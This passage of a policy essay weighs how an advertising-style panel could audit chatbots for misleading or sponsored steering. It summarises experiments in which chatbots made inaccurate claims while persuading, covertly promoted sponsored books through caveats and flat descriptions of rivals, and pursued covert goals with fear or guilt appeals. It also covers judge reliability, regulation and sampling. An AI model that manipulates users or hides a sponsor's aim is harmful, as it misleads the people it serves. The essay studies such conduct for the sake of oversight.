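Personalisation mattered less than many people had feared. Giving the model information about the participant added 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method added more than one point. This is somewhat reassuring for a panel, which would struggle to work out how a message exploited one person's psychology. But a company with years of someone's chat history might personalise more effectively, and the results for politics may not hold for shopping.

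Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to concentrate on information. They shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. But the extra facts were often wrong. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the information strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. Across all the experiments, about 81% of 466,769 claims were accurate.

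| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | about 0.9 | about 6.6 |

The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. The errors may be a by-product of trying to say so much. A panel that removed every false claim might therefore leave most of the persuasion in place. Checking facts would still be worthwhile, because a false claim can mislead someone even if it adds nothing to the overall shift in opinion.

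A shift in opinion also doesn't show that someone was misled. A person who hears five accurate arguments for a policy may change her mind for good reasons. The experiment measured opinions, so we can't tell from it how many people left with a false belief.

The study does offer a partial substitute for the advertiser's file. A language model with web search rated the accuracy of the claims, and on a subset its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Software can therefore check very large numbers of express claims. But it would probably pass the kettle conversation, because the false belief came from an implied claim.

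### Steering that one transcript can't reveal

A shopping experiment came closer to the kettle case. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running one of five leading models.

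| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

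Participants named the books they thought the chatbot was promoting, and their detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. When the chatbot openly pushed sponsored books, 22.3% of participants noticed any bias, compared with 14.6% when it hid its purpose. A panel that waited for complaints would therefore never hear from most of the people affected.

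The chatbots seldom invented facts. The tactics most strongly associated with the choice of a sponsored book were adding caveats about the other books and describing them briefly and flatly. The kettle chatbot used a similar tactic when it said opinions of the rival model were mixed. That may have been true, but a panel can't tell from one transcript whether a chatbot added a caveat to inform the user or to favour a sponsor.

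The panel could test whether sponsorship changed the chatbot's answers by repeating the conversation. Suppose it asked the chatbot about both kettles 200 times, with one kettle sponsored in half the runs and the other in the rest. If the chatbot called opinions "mixed" mainly for whichever kettle had no sponsor, the sponsorship would be the likely cause. A control ad in a consumer survey works the same way, but here the panel would need the developer's help to change the sponsor. Salvi and colleagues suggest independent audits of both system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model) and the model's behaviour.

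The experiment also shows why it is hard to tell whether steering changed a particular person's choice. About 61 in 100 people chose a sponsored book after active persuasion, compared with 22 in 100 using the search page. Persuasion therefore changed the choice of roughly 39 in 100 people, but nobody can tell which ones. Under the British test, an ad is misleading only if it is likely to change the average consumer's decision, and a comparison of groups is much better evidence of that than any single transcript.

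People didn't particularly regret their choices. When the researchers offered a dollar instead of the book, persuaded participants kept the book about as often as everyone else. After learning about the sponsorship, about five in 100 gave up a book they had previously kept. Choosing a pension would be a tougher test, because the stakes here were low and the books all came from lists of readers' favourites, which made it hard to end up with a very bad one.

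### People and language models as judges

People agree only moderately when they judge manipulation in conversations. For *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five students read dialogues and decided whether each contained manipulation. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.43. Anger and shaming were fairly easy to recognise, but denial and feigned innocence were difficult.

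Language models are much cheaper than people, and researchers now use them as judges. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 13 models advise a simulated user in 1,000 situations, such as planning a career or choosing a product. Another model scored each four-turn conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 kinds of manipulation. Fourteen people also scored 1,680 of the conversations, with two people scoring each one.

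The judges in that study could also read the tested model's written reasoning, which the simulated user never saw. Judges may find a hidden aim there, but the reasoning couldn't have shaped what the user understood, so judges who rely on it are assessing the model's intent rather than its effect on the user.

Simpler questions produce better agreement. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines how models respond when users disagree with them. It sorts what happened to the model's original claim into four categories. The machine judge and a human had a kappa of 0.52 on this question, and two humans had 0.54. The machine therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but that is a low standard here. When both humans chose the same category, the machine chose it only 45% of the time. This rose to 85% when the question was reduced to whether the model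 had kept or dropped its claim.

A panel should therefore ask its assessors narrow questions. They would probably answer "Did the chatbot correct the user's belief about five cups?" more consistently than "How manipulative was this, from 0 to 10?"

Even consistent scores may measure the wrong thing. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They gave the model a covert goal in each conversation, but told only one of the two versions to pursue it with manipulative techniques. In conversations about public policy, a machine judge found at least one of eight techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of that version's responses and 8.8% of the other's.

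Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Counting techniques can show that a model behaves badly, but it is a poor guide to whether the model misled anyone.

The team tested its judge against 5,401 annotations, mostly by crowd-workers. It had not validated the judge on health or finance, so it used the judge only on policy conversations. An AI persuasion panel should be equally careful about using a judge on subjects where it hasn't been tested.

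### Ads below the answer and inside it

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026), it promised that the ads would be clearly labelled and separate from the answers, would not influence the answers, and would not appear near sensitive topics such as health or politics. OpenAI also said it would not show ads to users it believed were under 18. NAI's *Advertising in AI Chatbots* (2026) includes a screenshot from May of a Volkswagen ad below an answer. Browne Jacobson's *Advertising in ChatGPT* reports that UK users see ads on the free plan and the cheaper "Go" plan.

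Legally, an ad in that position is much like any other. Mondaq's *ASA and CAP Annual Report 2025* explains that the ASA applies the same standards to ads within AI services. RPC's *ASA clarifies its jurisdiction over cross-border online ads* (2026) says the ASA's remit includes paid online ads aimed at UK consumers, wherever the advertiser is based. In the United States, such an ad falls under the FTC's rules on deception and within NAD's remit.

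If nobody paid for the answer above the ad, the ASA treats it as part of the product and can't rule on it. If a kettle maker had paid for the recommendation, it would be hard to deny that this was advertising, which the CAP Code requires to be obviously identifiable. But the ASA would first have to find out about the payment, which neither the user nor a rival could see.

The FTC proposed going further in a draft policy statement, published on 1 July 2026, about companies that steer their AI systems "contrary to reasonable consumer expectations" (quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services*, 2026). BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) explains that under the draft, deceiving consumers about an AI system's objectives would break federal law. This would seem to cover a chatbot with secret instructions to sell one brand of kettle. The FTC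 took comments until 31 July, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). Even a final version would carry limited legal weight, because a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance.

A bill that Representative Magaziner introduced in the US House, the *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), would also make AI tools disclose sponsored content in their responses. The FTC's draft includes a safe harbour for disclosure, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). Disclosure would help a panel tell which answers were ads, but it might do less for users. In the book experiment, the effect of a warning and labels on people's choices was small enough to be due to chance.

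### A million flagged conversations, or 400 at random

If software flagged a million conversations as possibly misleading and a panel handled them as the ASA handled its cases in 2025, about 1.5%, or roughly 15,000, would become formal investigations. That is about 39 times the ASA's actual number. At the ASA's average costs, handling all million conversations would cost about £108 million, more than eight times its income. Half of that money would go on conversations the panel decided not to investigate. A Council member's reading, which now takes two or three hours a week, would take 80 to 120.

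On a service with 100 million conversations a day, software that flagged just 1% of them would flag a million every day.

If the panel only wants to know how often the chatbot misleads people, it can draw 400 conversations at random. Suppose it judges 20 of them misleading, a rate of 5%. The usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400) = 0.021

The true rate is therefore probably between about 3% and 7%. The margin of error is practically the same whether the 400 conversations were drawn from a million or a billion. The political conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so an assessor who spent that long on each could read all 400 in 60 hours.

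Ruling on cases requires a different design from estimating how often AI misleads people, mainly because the two tasks need different conversations. For rulings, a panel should look for conversations that raise a serious or unsettled question, even if they are unrepresentative. It should hear the company's side, give reasons and allow an appeal, because the ruling may force the company to change its product.

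That would ruin an estimate. Every conversation must have a known chance of selection, and assessors should answer the same question about each one without knowing whether the software flagged it. The company needn't defend all 400 conversations, although it should be able to challenge the method. An uphold rate can't replace the estimate because it doesn't show how often the chatbot misleads people. But even a reliable estimate of 5% doesn't help the 50,000 users misled in every million conversations.

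Random samples also have limits:

- **Rare harms.** If a chatbot gives one user in 10,000 a dangerously false idea about a medicine, a sample of 400 has only a 4% chance of including such a case. Finding these cases takes complaints and targeted searches.
- **Small changes.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 4% between two versions of a chatbot, a panel would need about 6,700 conversations from each.
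- **The panel's own mistakes.** If assessors caught every misleading conversation but also condemned one harmless conversation in 20, a true rate of 5% would look like almost 10%. The margin of error covers only the luck of the draw, so a larger sample wouldn't correct this.

A panel could both estimate how many conversations are misleading and issue rulings on instructive cases, if it selected conversations separately for each purpose. Suppose software flags 10,000 conversations out of a million. The panel judges a random 200 of those and finds half misleading, which implies 5,000 misleading conversations in the flagged group. It also judges a random 1,000 of the other 990,000 and finds 2% misleading, which implies another 19,800. The estimated overall rate is about 2.5%, and most of the misleading conversations are among those the software didn't flag. The panel could then choose a few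 of the most instructive conversations for full rulings.

### Who might run one

The organisation behind NAD has taken a first step through its foundation, the Center for Industry Self-Regulation. The foundation's *AI Chatbot Accountability Initiative* describes a plan to bring together AI developers, consumer brands, mental health professionals and advocacy groups to discuss the safety of children and teenagers. The foundation lists misplaced trust and deceptive practices among the risks, but it is still inviting participants. Mary Engle, the parent organisation's executive vice president for policy, argues in *AI Chatbot Companions* that companies can set standards together without waiting for legislation. Engle's model is the Children's Advertising Review Unit, which has overseen American advertising to children since 1974.

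Others want outside testing or new laws. Fathom's *The Governance Gap in Companion Chatbots* proposes that Independent Verification Organizations test companion chatbots. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report*, written for the state's legislature, concludes that AI companies have not shown enough commitment to confirming safety voluntarily. It recommends laws requiring transparency so that the public can oversee the companies.

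None of these proposals describes a panel that would rule on an ordinary adult's conversation about a kettle. The Virginia approach would probably do the most to make such a panel possible, because a panel can't draw a random sample of records if companies are free to withhold them.

#### Privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Removing names wouldn't always hide who they are, and removing personal details could remove evidence the panel needs, such as the five cups of tea. The panel could ask users for permission, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse, and someone who doesn't know a chatbot misled her has no special reason to volunteer.

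Paying people to hold test conversations avoids most of this, and both large experiments used this method. Simulated users would be cheaper but less reliable. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative techniques in conversations with simulated users than in those with real people. A panel could use paid testers for most of its work and a smaller random sample of real conversations, with users' permission, to check whether the tests were realistic.

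#### Independence

The ASA says it doesn't know which advertisers pay its levy, but a panel funded by a handful of AI companies would almost certainly know who its funders were. It would also depend on those companies for records, system prompts and test versions, so it would need a way to confirm that a sample they described as random really was random.

Using language models as judges can add another connection between the judge and a company being tested. In *CogManip*, OpenAI's GPT-4o both played the user and judged the conversations. Of the five tested models with very high general ability scores, only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was outside the most manipulative group. GPT-5.4 may well deserve its good result, but a panel could defend such a result more easily if the judge came from a company with no product in the test.

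#### Politics and morals

One question in the Google DeepMind study was whether the British government should invest in high-speed rail rather than expand local transport. A panel can check a chatbot's claims about the cost of a railway but not whether the railway is worth the money, and it has no agreed standard for which facts a fair answer should include. The kettle example is simpler because the woman's purpose determines which facts matter. The CAP Code avoids part of this problem by exempting ads whose main function is to influence voters in an election or referendum.

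Many people would call a panel politically biased even if it judged only facts. In recent experiments, chatbots made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-wing candidates, according to an expert quoted by Science Media Centre España. A panel that applied the same standard to everyone would therefore criticise arguments for those candidates more often.

Governments also disagree about accuracy. The FTC's July proposal is partly about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends" (quoted in PYMNTS, *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots*, 2026). The FTC singles out Colorado's AI law, which it says may push companies to make their systems less accurate to avoid liability for discrimination. A panel that had to choose between Colorado and the FTC would be making a political decision, however carefully it read the transcripts.

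A panel could sensibly start with conversations about products, money and health, where outside evidence can often settle what is true. On politics, it could publish how often each chatbot's factual claims are wrong, broken down by the side the chatbot was arguing for, and leave voters to draw their own conclusions.
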